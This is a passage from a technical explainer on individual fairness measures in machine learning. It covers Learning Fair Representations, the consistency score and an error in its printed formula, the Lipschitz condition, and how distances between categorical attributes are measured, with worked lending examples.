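The reconstruction term, L_x, counteracts this. The program reconstructs each record from its recoding by averaging the prototypes, weighted by the person's probabilities, and L_x is the sum of the squared errors. For the applicant with 13 years of schooling, the reconstruction is 0.73 × 12 + 0.27 × 16, or about 13.1 years. If schooling had no weight, the reconstruction would be 14 years for everyone, which is off by two years for applicants with 12 or 16.

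The prediction term, L_y, compares ŷ with the outcome y in the training records, where y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. It adds −log ŷ for each person with a good outcome and −log(1 − ŷ) for each person with a bad one. The applicant with a predicted chance of 33 per cent adds about 1.1 if the outcome was good and 0.4 if it was bad. Because of this term, the learned distance depends partly on past outcomes. An attribute that helps predict them tends to get more weight, even if the outcomes reflect old prejudices, and only the parity term counteracts this.

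Zemel and colleagues use nearest neighbours only after training, to test the decisions. The training objective does not compare pairs of people. They expect individual fairness to follow from the design, because everyone in a group goes through the same formula, so people with similar records get similar probabilities. But nothing in the training limits how differently two similar people may be treated.

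### Equal rates for every vendor

LFR applies parity to the prototypes and not directly to the decisions, because the impartial party doesn't know what the vendor will decide. This is enough as long as a person's chance of acceptance is an average of the prototypes' chances, weighted by the person's probability of being mapped to each prototype. If both groups have the same average probability for every prototype, they then have the same average chance of acceptance, whatever chances the vendor attaches to the prototypes.

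When the averages are only nearly equal, the gap in acceptance rates is at most L_z/2, the total variation distance between the groups' average probabilities. In the schooling example, the limit is 38 percentage points and the actual gap is 19.

Zemel and colleagues make the stronger claim that the recoding can turn any classification algorithm into a fair one. As in the framework of Dwork and colleagues, this holds if the vendor receives only the randomly drawn prototype, but it can fail if the vendor sees the probabilities. Suppose that every woman has a probability of 0.5 for each of two prototypes, while half of the men are certain to get one and half the other. The average probabilities are then the same for men and women, so L_z is 0, but a vendor who sees each person's probabilities could refuse every woman by refusing everyone with two equal probabilities.

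Later work took up the problem of vendors with unknown aims. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) train the recoding against an adversary, a second program that tries to predict people's group from the recoded data. They match the adversary's objective to the kind of group fairness they want and prove worst-case guarantees. These guarantees cover group criteria, including statistical parity, but not the treatment of similar individuals.

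### The experiments

Zemel and colleagues tested LFR on the *Adult* and *German Credit* data and on a larger medical dataset from the Heritage Health Prize, a competition to predict hospital stays. The medical dataset describes 147,473 patients by 1,157 attributes. Its task was to predict whether a patient would spend any days in hospital in a given year, and the two groups were patients over 65 and everyone else.

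They compared LFR with three other methods. The first was ordinary logistic regression, a classifier with no adjustment for fairness. The second, Fair Naive Bayes, ranks people by how likely they are to have a good outcome. It then relabels the highest-ranked refusals in the protected group as acceptances until both groups have the same acceptance rate, and trains a classifier on the new labels. The third was regularised logistic regression, which adds a penalty for dependence between the predictions and the protected attribute.

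The settings chosen for each method affect how much fairness it trades for accuracy. For LFR, Zemel and colleagues fixed A_x at 0.01 and tried five values from 0.1 to 10 for A_y, and the same five values plus 0 for A_z. On a separate validation set, they first selected the settings that minimised discrimination, which they defined as the absolute difference between the groups' average predictions. They also selected the settings that maximised accuracy minus discrimination.

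Zemel and colleagues published the results as bar charts. On all three datasets and with both ways of selecting settings, LFR reduced discrimination to very low values while keeping accuracy fairly high. Fair Naive Bayes did well on *Adult* but much worse on the larger medical dataset. Regularised logistic regression was more reliable but did not match LFR overall. Zemel and colleagues found LFR's performance surprising because it reduces discrimination only indirectly, through the prototypes.

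A useless classifier can do well under either way of selecting settings. One that gives everyone the same result has no discrimination, so minimising discrimination alone can favour it. It can also score well when discrimination is subtracted from accuracy. About three quarters of the people in *Adult* earn $50,000 or less, so predicting this for everyone gives an accuracy of 0.75, no discrimination and a score of 0.75. A perfect classifier would score only 0.80, because the true rates for men and women differ by 20 percentage points. *iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019), a paper on a later recoding method, reports that ordinary logistic regression on the same data had an accuracy of 0.84 and a gap of 0.19 between men and women. Its score of 0.65 is lower than the score for giving everyone the same prediction.

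Zemel and colleagues also checked how much the recoding revealed about people's group. On *Adult*, the largest difference between men and women in the average probability of any prototype was 0.0027, and the other datasets gave similar results. Even with 30 prototypes, a vendor who received only the randomly drawn prototype could not produce a gap of more than about 4 percentage points between men's and women's acceptance rates. In another test, a linear predictor trained to guess each person's group did considerably worse with the recoded data than with the original records. Neither comparing averages nor training a linear predictor can reveal the pattern in which every woman has equal probabilities for two prototypes.

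Zemel and colleagues also tested whether one recoding could serve several purposes. They removed age from the *Adult* records and trained LFR with income as the outcome and sex as the protected attribute. They then used the prototype probabilities to predict age. Compared with a linear predictor that used the records directly, this reduced accuracy by less than 7 per cent and discrimination between men and women by more than 97 per cent.

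The parity term almost guarantees the large fall in discrimination, because once men and women have nearly the same average probabilities, any linear prediction from those probabilities has nearly the same average for both. The small loss of accuracy is more informative, since LFR was trained without access to age and still kept most of the information useful for predicting it. However, this was one test on a single dataset, and age and income are related.

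### The consistency score

To evaluate individual fairness, Zemel and colleagues introduced the consistency score, written yNN. For each person, it compares the prediction with the average prediction for that person's k nearest neighbours. The score is 1 minus the average gap:

yNN = 1 − (1/N) × the sum over all people n of |ŷ_n − (1/k) × the sum of ŷ_j over n's k nearest neighbours j|

N is the number of people. A score of 1 means that everyone has the same prediction as the average of their neighbours.

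In the six-person example with k = 5, each person's neighbours are the other five people, so finding them requires no distance measure. The lender refused A (ŷ = 0) and accepted everyone else (ŷ = 1).

| Person | Own result | Neighbours' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, D, E and F (each) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The gaps add up to 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. Their average over six people is 0.333, so the consistency score is 0.667.

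Half of the total comes from A, and the other half comes from the five people who got loans, because each has A as a neighbour with a different result. The score would be the same if the lender had accepted A and refused the other five. It measures disagreement between neighbours, so users still have to find out which decisions were wrong.

### An error in the printed formula

The formula above is a corrected version. The one in the paper is

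1 − (1/(N × k)) × the sum over all people n of |ŷ_n − the sum of ŷ_j over n's k nearest neighbours j|

The formula divides by k outside the absolute-value bars, so it subtracts the neighbours' total, rather than their average, from the person's own prediction. In the six-person example, A's gap is now |0 − 5| = 5, and each of the others has a gap of |1 − 4| = 3. The gaps add up to 20, and dividing by 6 × 5 gives 0.667, so the score is 1 − 0.667 = 0.333.

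The formula also goes wrong when the lender treats everyone alike:

| Decisions | Corrected formula | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse A, accept the other five | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Accept only A | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| Accept everyone | 1 | 0.2 |
| Refuse everyone | 1 | 1 |

If the lender reversed its decision on A, the printed formula would lower its score from 0.333 to 0.2, even though all six applicants would then have the same result. The formula gives the right gap for a refused applicant, because the applicant's own prediction is 0 and the neighbours' total can be divided by k before or after the subtraction. An accepted applicant's gap is 0 if exactly one neighbour was accepted, and it grows with every further acceptance. Accepting everyone gives a score of 1/k for any k, so the score falls as more neighbours are included.

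The formula almost certainly contains a printing error. Zemel and colleagues write that values close to 1 mean that similar people get similar treatment, which is not true of the printed formula.

Lahoti and colleagues mention in a footnote that they fixed "a minor bug in the formula", but the error has still spread. Three years later, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) reprinted the original version in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, a survey of 341 publications. But another survey, *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* by Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), puts the division by k inside the bars.

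The faulty formula also appears in version 0.3.0 of the documentation for AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness measures first released by IBM. A later version has the corrected formula. The toolkit's users probably got sensible numbers anyway, because the code compares each person with the neighbours' average, even in a copy where the explanatory comment contains the faulty formula. Someone who wrote their own program from that comment would get the wrong score.

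The score is not widely used. Of the 324 publications with experiments that Hort and colleagues found, four used consistency and one used its reverse, inconsistency. By comparison, 136 used the difference in acceptance rates between groups, which measures statistical parity.

### Two ways to repair it

There are two simple ways to correct the formula, and they do not always give the same score. One is to move the division by k inside the bars, which gives the gap between a person's prediction and the neighbours' average. AIF360 does this, as does *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*. The other is to leave the division where it is and move the sum over neighbours outside the bars:

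1 − (1/(N × k)) × the sum over all people n, and over n's k nearest neighbours j, of |ŷ_n − ŷ_j|

This formula, which Lahoti and colleagues chose, compares the person with each neighbour separately and averages the gaps. In the six-person example, each person has five neighbours, which makes 30 comparisons. Only the ten that involve A show a difference, five when A is compared with the others and five when each of them is compared with A. That is a third of the comparisons, so the score is again 0.667.

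The two repairs agree when every decision is yes or no. If a person's result is 0, no neighbour's result can be lower, and if it is 1, none can be higher. The differences between a person's result and their neighbours' results therefore never have opposite signs, so taking the absolute value before or after averaging gives the same answer.

With probabilities, differences in opposite directions can cancel when the neighbours are averaged. Suppose an applicant has a 0.5 chance of a loan and two neighbours have chances of 0 and 1. The neighbours' average is 0.5, so the applicant's gap to the average is 0. But the applicant's chance differs from each neighbour's by 0.5, so the average pairwise gap is 0.5. If these three are the only people in the data and k = 2, the score for the group is 0.5 with the neighbours' average and 0.333 with pairwise gaps.

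The gap between a prediction and its neighbours' average cannot exceed the average pairwise gap, so the score based on the neighbours' average is always at least as high as the pairwise score. Zhao and Ng prove a related result for their measure, which uses a weighted average. If a prediction is close to each of its neighbours, it must be close to their average, but the reverse need not hold. They therefore call their measure a relaxation of pairwise fairness.

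The pairwise version is closer to the Lipschitz condition, which also compares people two at a time. The choice between the two versions affects LFR because ŷ is a weighted average over prototypes, so it is usually a fraction. Both versions give the same score when an auditor applies them to a lender's final yes-or-no decisions.

### Which neighbours the score uses

A consistency score also depends on how the program finds the neighbours. Zemel and colleagues searched the full set of examples to get the most accurate neighbours, but they do not name the distance they used in the main text of their paper. They also do not say whether they used LFR's weighted distance, which compares people with prototypes, for the score.

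Two surveys fill the gap with different distances. Waller and colleagues state that the neighbours come from Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all attributes. Hort and colleagues associate the paper with Euclidean (straight-line) distance, with weights for the attributes. The two distances can rank people differently. Suppose one person differs from an applicant by 3 on one attribute, and another differs by 2 on each of two attributes. The Manhattan distances are 3 and 4, but the Euclidean distances are 3 and about 2.8, so the nearest neighbour changes.

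Implementations also differ on whether people count as their own neighbours. In the experiments on explaining refusals, Waller and colleagues left each person out of their own set of neighbours. AIF360 searches the whole dataset for each person's nearest records, including that person's own record. Each person is at distance 0 from themselves, so with the default setting of five neighbours, the comparison usually covers the person and four others.

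This makes decisions look more consistent than they are. Because one of the k results is the person's own, the gap to the average is only (k − 1)/k times the gap to the average of the other k − 1 people. With k = 1, the score is 1 whatever the lender decides, unless some people have identical records. For the six applicants, if distance is the number of mismatched attributes, A's gap falls from 1 to 0.8. E's gap falls to 0 because A is furthest from E and is no longer among E's neighbours. The total score is between 0.733 and 0.833, depending on how the program breaks ties, compared with 0.667 when nobody counts as their own neighbour.

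The Python package fairdo avoids this by requesting one more neighbour than it needs and dropping the nearest, normally the person's own record. It then averages the pairwise gaps. Two programs can therefore produce different consistency scores for the same predictions, data and k. A published score means little without the distance measure, the number of neighbours, the formula and an account of how the person's own record was handled.

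### How consistent LFR's decisions are

Zemel and colleagues report that, among the models they selected for low discrimination, LFR had the best consistency on all three datasets. They show this result only in a bar chart. They think this is probably because the training rewards the recoding for preserving information about people.

Lahoti and colleagues later published exact figures for LFR. They applied logistic regression to the recoded data and measured consistency by averaging the pairwise gaps between each person's prediction and those of their ten nearest neighbours, leaving protected attributes out of the distance. They also reported accuracy and the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random person with a good outcome above a random person with a bad one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

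| Data | *Adult*: accuracy | *Adult*: AUC | *Adult*: consistency | *German Credit*: accuracy | *German Credit*: AUC | *German Credit*: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| LFR, tuned for AUC and consistency | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| LFR, tuned for consistency only | 0.76 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
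| iFair, tuned for AUC and consistency | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

When LFR also had to predict well, it was only slightly more consistent than the original records on *Adult* and slightly less consistent on *German Credit*. It did better on COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants and whether they reoffended, where consistency rose from 0.84 to 0.88. Lahoti and colleagues, who produced these figures, tuned LFR differently from the original experiment and ignored statistical parity. On *Adult*, the balanced version of LFR had a gap of 26 percentage points between men and women, compared with 19 for the original records. The very low discrimination in the original paper therefore depended on selecting models for low discrimination.

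The version of LFR with perfect consistency on *Adult* had an AUC of 0.51, so it distinguished high earners from low earners hardly better than chance. Its accuracy of 0.76 is about what a classifier gets by predicting a low income for everyone. The easiest way to make neighbours agree is to discard whatever distinguishes them, so this result casts doubt on the idea that consistency comes from preserving information.

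Lahoti and colleagues argue that LFR tries to reconcile too many aims. Their method, iFair, replaces the parity term with a training penalty that grows as the distance between two people in the recoded data diverges from their distance in the original records without the protected attributes. On small artificial datasets, iFair was more accurate and more consistent than LFR, while LFR came closer to statistical parity. On *German Credit*, iFair had higher consistency than LFR (0.85 versus 0.77) but a lower AUC (0.59 versus 0.64).

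## How the two tests of fairness differ

The proposals of Dwork and colleagues and of Zemel and colleagues address different problems. A metric specifies how alike two people are. The nearest-neighbours rule uses a metric to select whom to compare someone with. The Lipschitz condition also uses a metric, but it applies to every pair of people and allows larger differences in treatment between people who are less alike.

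An auditor can therefore apply both rules to the same distance. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* does this with Euclidean distance, chosen for simplicity, so its version of the Lipschitz condition is not specific to any task. The nearest-neighbour rule can also use the earlier task-specific metric for the six-person example, which gives the most weight to education and none to race. A's two nearest neighbours are then D and B, who both have the same degree as A and got loans, so the gap between A's outcome and their average is 1.

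Some software makes it awkward to combine nearest neighbours with a task-specific metric. The consistency function in AIF360 accepts people's features, their results and the number of neighbours, but has no setting for the distance. Users have to build the metric into the features, for instance by dropping or rescaling columns.

### Order and scale

Nearest neighbours depend only on the order of the distances. Multiplying every distance by ten leaves each person's neighbours and the consistency score unchanged, but it makes the Lipschitz condition ten times looser. Two applicants at distance 0.05, whose chances of a loan could differ by at most 5 percentage points, are now at distance 0.5 and may differ by up to 50. Squaring every distance also preserves the neighbours, but it tightens the condition for people less than 1 apart, since a distance of 0.5 becomes 0.25.

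The Lipschitz condition therefore requires more from whoever builds the metric. To find A's nearest neighbours, a panel of experts only has to judge whether B or C is more like A. To apply the Lipschitz condition, the panel must also decide how much difference in treatment a given difference between people can justify. With a ready-made distance, this scale depends on the arbitrary choice of units. If a program measures every attribute in units a tenth of the size, all Euclidean distances grow tenfold, and a classifier that used to fail the condition may pass even though none of its decisions have changed.

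The neighbour rule ignores how far away the neighbours are. Zhao and Ng avoid this by comparing each person only with people inside a fixed radius, but then some people have nobody to be compared with. This happened to 1.5 per cent of people in their test data from *Adult* and about a quarter in WHAS, a set of 481 medical records. Their method includes each person in their own local average, so anyone without neighbours has a gap of exactly 0 and appears to be treated perfectly fairly. Zhao and Ng warn against reading this as evidence of fairness, and separately report the share of people with at least one neighbour.

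The Lipschitz condition doesn't require choosing a radius or a number of neighbours. An unusual applicant is far from everyone else, so each comparison only weakly limits how the lender may treat that applicant.

### Passing one test and failing the other

Neither test implies the other, even when both use the same distance. Suppose a lender has two applicants at distance 1, accepts one and refuses the other. Their chances of acceptance differ by 1, the most the Lipschitz condition allows at that distance. But with k = 1, each applicant is compared only with the other, whose outcome differs by 1, so the consistency score is 0, the lowest possible.

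Now suppose there are two clusters of six applicants each. People in the same cluster are 0.01 apart, and people in different clusters are 0.1 apart. The lender accepts everyone in one cluster and refuses everyone in the other. With k = 5, each person's neighbours are the other five in their cluster, who all got the same result, so the consistency score is 1. But the Lipschitz condition allows outcomes to differ by at most 0.1 between the clusters, and all 36 pairs of people from different clusters violate it.

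The clusters could be Black and white applicants with nearly identical records, under a distance that gives race a small weight. A lender that refused every Black applicant would again have a consistency score of 1. To satisfy the Lipschitz condition, it would have to bring the two groups' chances of approval within 10 percentage points of each other, say 45 and 55 per cent, and its consistency score would still be 1.

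The score is perfect only when k is smaller than the cluster. With k = 6, everyone has one neighbour from the other cluster, and the score falls to 0.833. With k = 11, everyone is compared with everyone else, and it falls to 0.455. In a large dataset, where each cluster might contain thousands of people, the usual five or ten neighbours would all come from a person's own cluster.

### Who else is in the data

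The consistency score can also change when nobody's treatment does. Suppose the two applicants at distance 1 each gain a near-twin at distance 0.05 who gets the same result. Everyone is still 1 away from the people with the opposite result. But with k = 1, each applicant's nearest neighbour is now their twin, so the score rises from 0 to 1.

Adding new applicants does not change the constraint on the original pair, because that constraint depends only on the distance between them. The new applicants bring new constraints, but if there are two outcomes and the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, these cannot force the original pair's chances any closer together.

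Zhao and Ng accept that a person's score on their measure depends on the comparison group. They suggest comparing a single new applicant with a fixed reference population, but a lender could still change the applicant's score by choosing a different population.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to prove unfair treatment. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. Two people who violate the Lipschitz condition provide such evidence, no matter who else applies. A large gap between an applicant and their five nearest neighbours also involves only a few people, but it can disappear if five new applicants are closer and replace those neighbours.

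One applicant can be another's nearest neighbour without the reverse being true, even though the distance between them is the same in both directions. Suppose three applicants have credit scores of 600, 640 and 650, and k = 1. The nearest neighbour of the applicant with 600 is the one with 640, whose own nearest neighbour is the one with 650. If the lender refuses only the applicant with 600, that person's gap is 1 and the other two gaps are 0, so the consistency score is 0.667. If it refuses only the applicant with 650, two gaps are 1 and the score is 0.333.

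One refusal therefore lowers the score twice as much as the other. An inconsistent decision about an unusual applicant often counts only once, because that applicant is nobody's neighbour, while the same decision about a typical applicant counts again whenever someone who has them as a neighbour is compared with their own neighbours.

### When the condition guarantees consistency

The Lipschitz condition guarantees a high consistency score if everyone's neighbours are close enough. Zhao and Ng prove a bound that makes this precise. Suppose the predictions for any two people within a distance τ of each other differ by at most c times the distance between them. In the original Lipschitz condition, c is 1. Then the prediction for any person differs by at most cτ from a weighted average of the predictions for people within τ of that person.

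The proof takes two steps:

|own prediction − weighted average| ≤ weighted average of |own prediction − neighbour's prediction| ≤ cτ

As with the two versions of the consistency score, the gap to the neighbours' weighted average is at most the weighted average of the gaps to each neighbour. Each of those gaps is at most c times the distance to that neighbour, and that distance is at most τ. Because the weights add up to 1, the gap to the weighted average is at most cτ.

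Giving each of the k neighbours a weight of 1/k extends the bound to the consistency score. If a classifier satisfies the original condition and everyone's neighbours are within a distance of 0.1, the score is at least 0.9. For the two applicants at distance 1, the bound guarantees only a score of at least 0, and their score is 0.

The bound is uninformative when the radius is large. Zhao and Ng use a radius of 5 in their main experiments. With c = 1, the bound allows two probabilities to differ by up to 5, but they can never differ by more than 1. A radius of 5 gives a useful limit only if c is below 0.2.

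The converse fails, as Zhao and Ng point out, because differences in opposite directions can cancel. The consistency score can be high even when every pair in the data violates the Lipschitz condition. Suppose eleven applicants have credit scores of 600, 610 and so on up to 700, and their chances of a loan rise in equal steps from 0 to 100 per cent. Let the distance be the difference in credit scores divided by 550, as in the earlier example. Each difference in chances is then 5.5 times the distance, so all 55 pairs violate the condition. But with k = 2, each of the nine applicants in the middle has one neighbour just above and one just below, and the average of the neighbours' chances equals the applicant's own. Only the two applicants at the ends differ from their neighbours' average, by 0.15 each, so the consistency score is 0.97.

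### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Zhao and Ng tested how far the two kinds of measure agree. They trained small neural networks to predict income on *Adult* and reoffending on COMPAS, varying the strength of a penalty on the squared gap between each person's prediction and the local average. They measured each network in several ways. The table compares the networks trained without the penalty to those trained with the strongest penalty they tried.

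| Measure | *Adult*: no penalty | *Adult*: strongest penalty | COMPAS: no penalty | COMPAS: strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap to the local average | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.100 | 0.0002 |
| Mean difference between comparable pairs | 0.262 | 0.197 | 0.280 | 0.089 |
| Consistency score, k = 5 | 0.893 | 0.947 | 0.880 | 0.990 |
| AUC | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.618 |

All the fairness measures improved, but by very different amounts. On *Adult*, the gap to the local average fell by 81 per cent, while the difference between comparable pairs fell by 25 per cent. Under the strongest penalty, two people whom the method treats as comparable still differed by almost 20 percentage points on average. On COMPAS, the same two measures fell by 99.8 and 68 per cent respectively, but the network lost much of its already modest ability to predict who would reoffend.

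Zhao and Ng are right that the pairwise figures rule out cancellation as the only cause of the improvement. But anyone who looked only at the gap to the average would greatly overestimate how much more alike similar people's predictions had become. The two measures also weight people differently, since someone with many neighbours appears in many pairs but has only one gap, so cancellation may explain only part of the difference between their results.

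The local average in these experiments is also fairly broad. Zhao and Ng give closer people more weight, but with their settings someone at the edge of the radius counts about 97.5 per cent as much as someone at distance 0. In the *Adult* training data, between 5 and 10 per cent of all pairs fall within the radius. If the test data are similar, a typical person in them has several hundred neighbours, whereas the consistency score uses five.

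The two measures often single out different people. Zhao and Ng ranked people twice, once by their gap to the local average and once by how many of their five nearest neighbours had a different result. For the networks without a penalty, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 on *Adult* and −0.04 on COMPAS, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

One reason is that the consistency score here uses yes-or-no results, while the local average uses probabilities. One person in *Adult* had a 99.99 per cent predicted chance of a high income. All five neighbours were also predicted to have high incomes, so the person's consistency was perfect. But the gap between their probability and the local average was larger than almost anyone else's, because many people within the radius had much lower probabilities.

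Another person in *Adult* had the opposite result from all five nearest neighbours, yet one of the smallest gaps to the local average. Zhao and Ng attribute such cases to predictions just either side of the cutoff. That does not fit this case well, since the person's predicted chance was about 4 per cent, far from the usual cutoff of 50 per cent. In the test data, 1.5 per cent of people had no neighbours within the radius and therefore a gap of 0. This person's gap was among the lowest 0.01 per cent, so the radius probably left nobody to compare them with, although the nearest-neighbour rule found five people.

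A penalty on the average should reduce accuracy less than a penalty on every pair, because it is less strict. On *Adult*, the advantage was slight. When the mean difference between comparable pairs was about 0.23, the network's AUC was 0.877 with the averaged penalty and 0.873 with a standard pairwise penalty. On COMPAS, the AUCs in one comparison were 0.661 with the averaged penalty and 0.620 with the pairwise penalty, but the pairwise penalty had also brought predictions much closer to their local averages. Zhao and Ng do not claim that their method is better everywhere.

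### What an average hides

The consistency score averages twice, first over each person's neighbours and then over everyone in the data. Because of the second average, one person's bad treatment can have almost no effect on the score. In the six-person example with k = 5, the gaps add up to 2 and the score is 0.667. Suppose these six are among 1,000 applicants and remain one another's nearest neighbours, while everyone else gets the same result as their own neighbours. The gaps still add up to 2, but the score rises to 0.998, even though A is still refused.

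Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu took up this problem in *Beyond Consistency* (2025). According to *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, they were concerned that averaging may obscure individual fairness and that the score is sensitive to the choice of metric. Zhao and Ng give the formulas for two of the alternatives from Waller and colleagues. Both start from each person's consistency, which for yes-or-no results is the share of the k neighbours who got the same result as that person.

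The Proportional Consistency Score is the share of people whose consistency reaches a chosen threshold. Balanced Conditioned Consistency is the average consistency of everyone in the data, with anyone below the threshold counted as 0. In the six-person example, A's consistency is 0 and everyone else's is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the Proportional Consistency Score is 0.833, because five of the six people reach the threshold, and Balanced Conditioned Consistency is 0.667.

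Suppose a different lender has eight applicants, one for each combination of three yes-or-no attributes, and the distance between two people is the number of attributes on which they differ. With k = 3, each person's neighbours are the three people who differ from them on one attribute. If the lender decides by the first attribute alone, each person gets the same decision as two of their three neighbours. The average consistency is again 0.667, but nobody is as isolated as A, and the Proportional Consistency Score is 1.

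If the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the lender with six applicants still scores 0.833, but the lender with eight falls from 1 to 0. Whoever reports the scores can therefore make either lender look better by choosing the threshold.

The proportional score makes the *Adult* results easier to interpret. For the network without a penalty, the average consistency with five neighbours was 0.893. Its Proportional Consistency Score was 0.914 at a threshold of 0.5, so 8.6 per cent of people, or about 800 in a test set of roughly 9,300, got a different result from most of their neighbours. Under the strongest penalty, the share fell to 4.4 per cent.

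No summary identifies those 800 people, but the same researchers have released a dashboard, the Individual Consistency eXplorer, for looking at them directly. Its page on PyPI, an index of Python software, lists five measures of consistency. Users can set how the program measures the distance between attribute values, then view a person alongside the people most similar to them.

The Lipschitz condition avoids this problem as long as an auditor checks every pair, but summaries can weaken it too. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* divides the difference in predictions by the distance for each pair and reports the 99th percentile, because the maximum is less stable. Suppose a lender refuses one of 1,000 nearly identical applicants and accepts the rest. The refused applicant belongs to 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2 per cent. Every other pair has a ratio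 of 0, so the 99th percentile is also 0 and does not reflect the refusal.

### Better scores without fairer treatment

An earlier warning that high consistency can mislead was about a different score, called "prediction consistency". Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman (2024), in *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning*, measured it by changing the sex or age in each record and checking whether the prediction stayed the same. This score doesn't use nearest neighbours. If an auditor changed A's race in the six-person example, the new record would be identical to D's, so the check would compare the predictions for A and D.

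On *German Credit*, an ordinary logistic regression scored 0.940 when sex was changed. Two models with a penalty for treating similar people differently scored 0.958 and 0.963. Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues then counted how many pairs of people with different true credit ratings got the same prediction. The shares were about 31 and 30 per cent for the two models, only 2.7 and 1.9 percentage points higher than without the penalty. They concluded that a model can score well on prediction consistency even if the penalty has achieved little.

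This is weak evidence because the experiment used one dataset of 1,000 people and a similarity threshold so loose that it counted every pair as similar. Many of those pairs were not similar at all, and giving a good and a bad credit risk the same prediction may be a mistake.

A later experiment supports the warning better. In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) anonymised records before training a program on them. One of their methods makes details vaguer, or deletes records, until each remaining record in the training data is identical to several others. They then compared each person's prediction with those of the 100 nearest neighbours, giving more weight to closer ones.

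On *Adult*, the average difference between neighbours fell almost to 0 once the groups of identical records had at least ten members. This happened because anonymisation had removed the details that distinguished people, and people with identical records get identical predictions. The program had not learned to treat them more fairly. With groups of at least 100, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions had grown from 38 to almost 68 percentage points.

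The Lipschitz measure did not show the same improvement. Arcolezi and colleagues calculated it as the largest ratio, across pairs of people, of the difference in their predictions to the distance between them. Under this method of anonymisation, it tended to get worse for minimum group sizes from 2 to 50, though it improved under some other methods. One possible reason is that making records vaguer reduces the distance between people, so any remaining difference in their predictions is divided by a smaller number.

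To save computing time, this measure also compared each person only with their 100 nearest neighbours. It would therefore give a perfect result for two nearby clusters of 200 people each that got opposite decisions. Arcolezi and colleagues advise anyone who sees individual fairness scores improve after anonymisation to audit specific cases before concluding that people are being treated more equally.

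## Measuring distance between categories

Both tests need a distance, but much of the information about people comes as categories. Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes*, report that about three quarters of the COMPAS data consists of categorical attributes, including most of the protected ones. A program can subtract one age from another, but no arithmetic gives the distance from "private" to "local government". From the data, it can tell only whether two people have the same type of employer. A finer distance has to come from an ordering, a classification scheme, past outcomes or some other source, and each adds its own assumption about who is alike.

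### Counting mismatches

The simplest solution is the overlap distance, the count of mismatched attributes already used for the six-person example:

d(x, y) = the sum over all attributes i of d_i, where d_i is 0 if x and y have the same value and 1 if they do not

The distance from A is 2 to B, 2 to C, 1 to D, 3 to E and 2 to F. Leaving out race reduces each distance by 1.

This formula treats all mismatches as equally large, even within one attribute. A high-school diploma is as far from a bachelor's degree as a bachelor's is from a master's. Weights can make education count more than job type, but they cannot make one difference in education larger than another.

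Counting also produces many ties. Waller and colleagues removed two of the 14 attributes in *Adult*, and the remaining 12 allow only 13 distances, from 0 to 12. Their test set has 9,045 people, so for each person, the other 9,044 fall across 13 distances, an average of almost 700 people per distance.

An arbitrary choice between tied neighbours can change the result. Suppose the lender had refused C as well as A. With k = 2 and race included, A's neighbours are D and one of B, C and F, which are tied. If the program picks B or F, both neighbours got loans, and the gap between A's result and their average is 1. If it picks C, the gap is 0.5.

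### Ordered categories

Education has a natural order, and Waller and colleagues mention in a footnote that a different metric could use it. One way is to set a high-school diploma at 0, a bachelor's degree at 0.5 and a master's at 1, and to replace the mismatch with the difference between these numbers. With race left out, the overlap distance puts B, C and F all at distance 1 from A. The new distance keeps B at 1 but moves C and F to 0.5.

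The new numbers are based on treating the two steps in education as equal. The lender could instead count 12 years of schooling for high school, 16 for a bachelor's and 18 for a master's, and divide each difference by the full range of six years. F would then be closer to A than C is, at a distance of 0.33 compared with 0.67.

Ordering the education levels also makes education count for less. A difference of one level used to add 1 to the distance and now adds 0.5, while a different job type still adds 1. C and F are therefore now closer to A than B is, although nobody decided that job type should matter more than education.

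In *Encoding Matters*, Kopp, Maudet and colleagues found a similar effect in neural networks that make predictions. They trained small networks on five real datasets, including *Adult*, and three artificial ones, using only 50 examples of each outcome. They measured how heavily a network relied on certain attributes by shuffling the values of those attributes and checking how much the predictions changed. Encoding those attributes differently from the rest changed how heavily the network relied on them. They therefore suggest encoding all categorical attributes the same way, whether or not their values have an order.

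This advice makes more sense for a neural network than for a fixed distance formula, because a network can learn from examples that a master's degree ranks above a bachelor's. With a distance formula, it is better to keep the order of the degrees and deliberately choose how much weight to give education.

Numbering categories that have no natural order creates misleading distances between them. If a program numbers private employment 1, self-employment 2 and local government 3, private employment is twice as far from local government as self-employment is. In experiments by Kopp and colleagues, arbitrary numbering generally gave the least accurate predictions.

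### Cutting numbers into bands

Some programs do the reverse and turn numbers into categories, so that they can count mismatches on every attribute. Waller and colleagues do this with age in the Bank Marketing dataset, which records whether customers took out a term deposit. They put everyone under 25 or over 60 in one band and everyone else in another. On age, a 24-year-old is therefore at distance 0 from a 75-year-old but at distance 1 from a 25-year-old. The bands follow the protected groups used in earlier research and were not designed to measure similarity in age.

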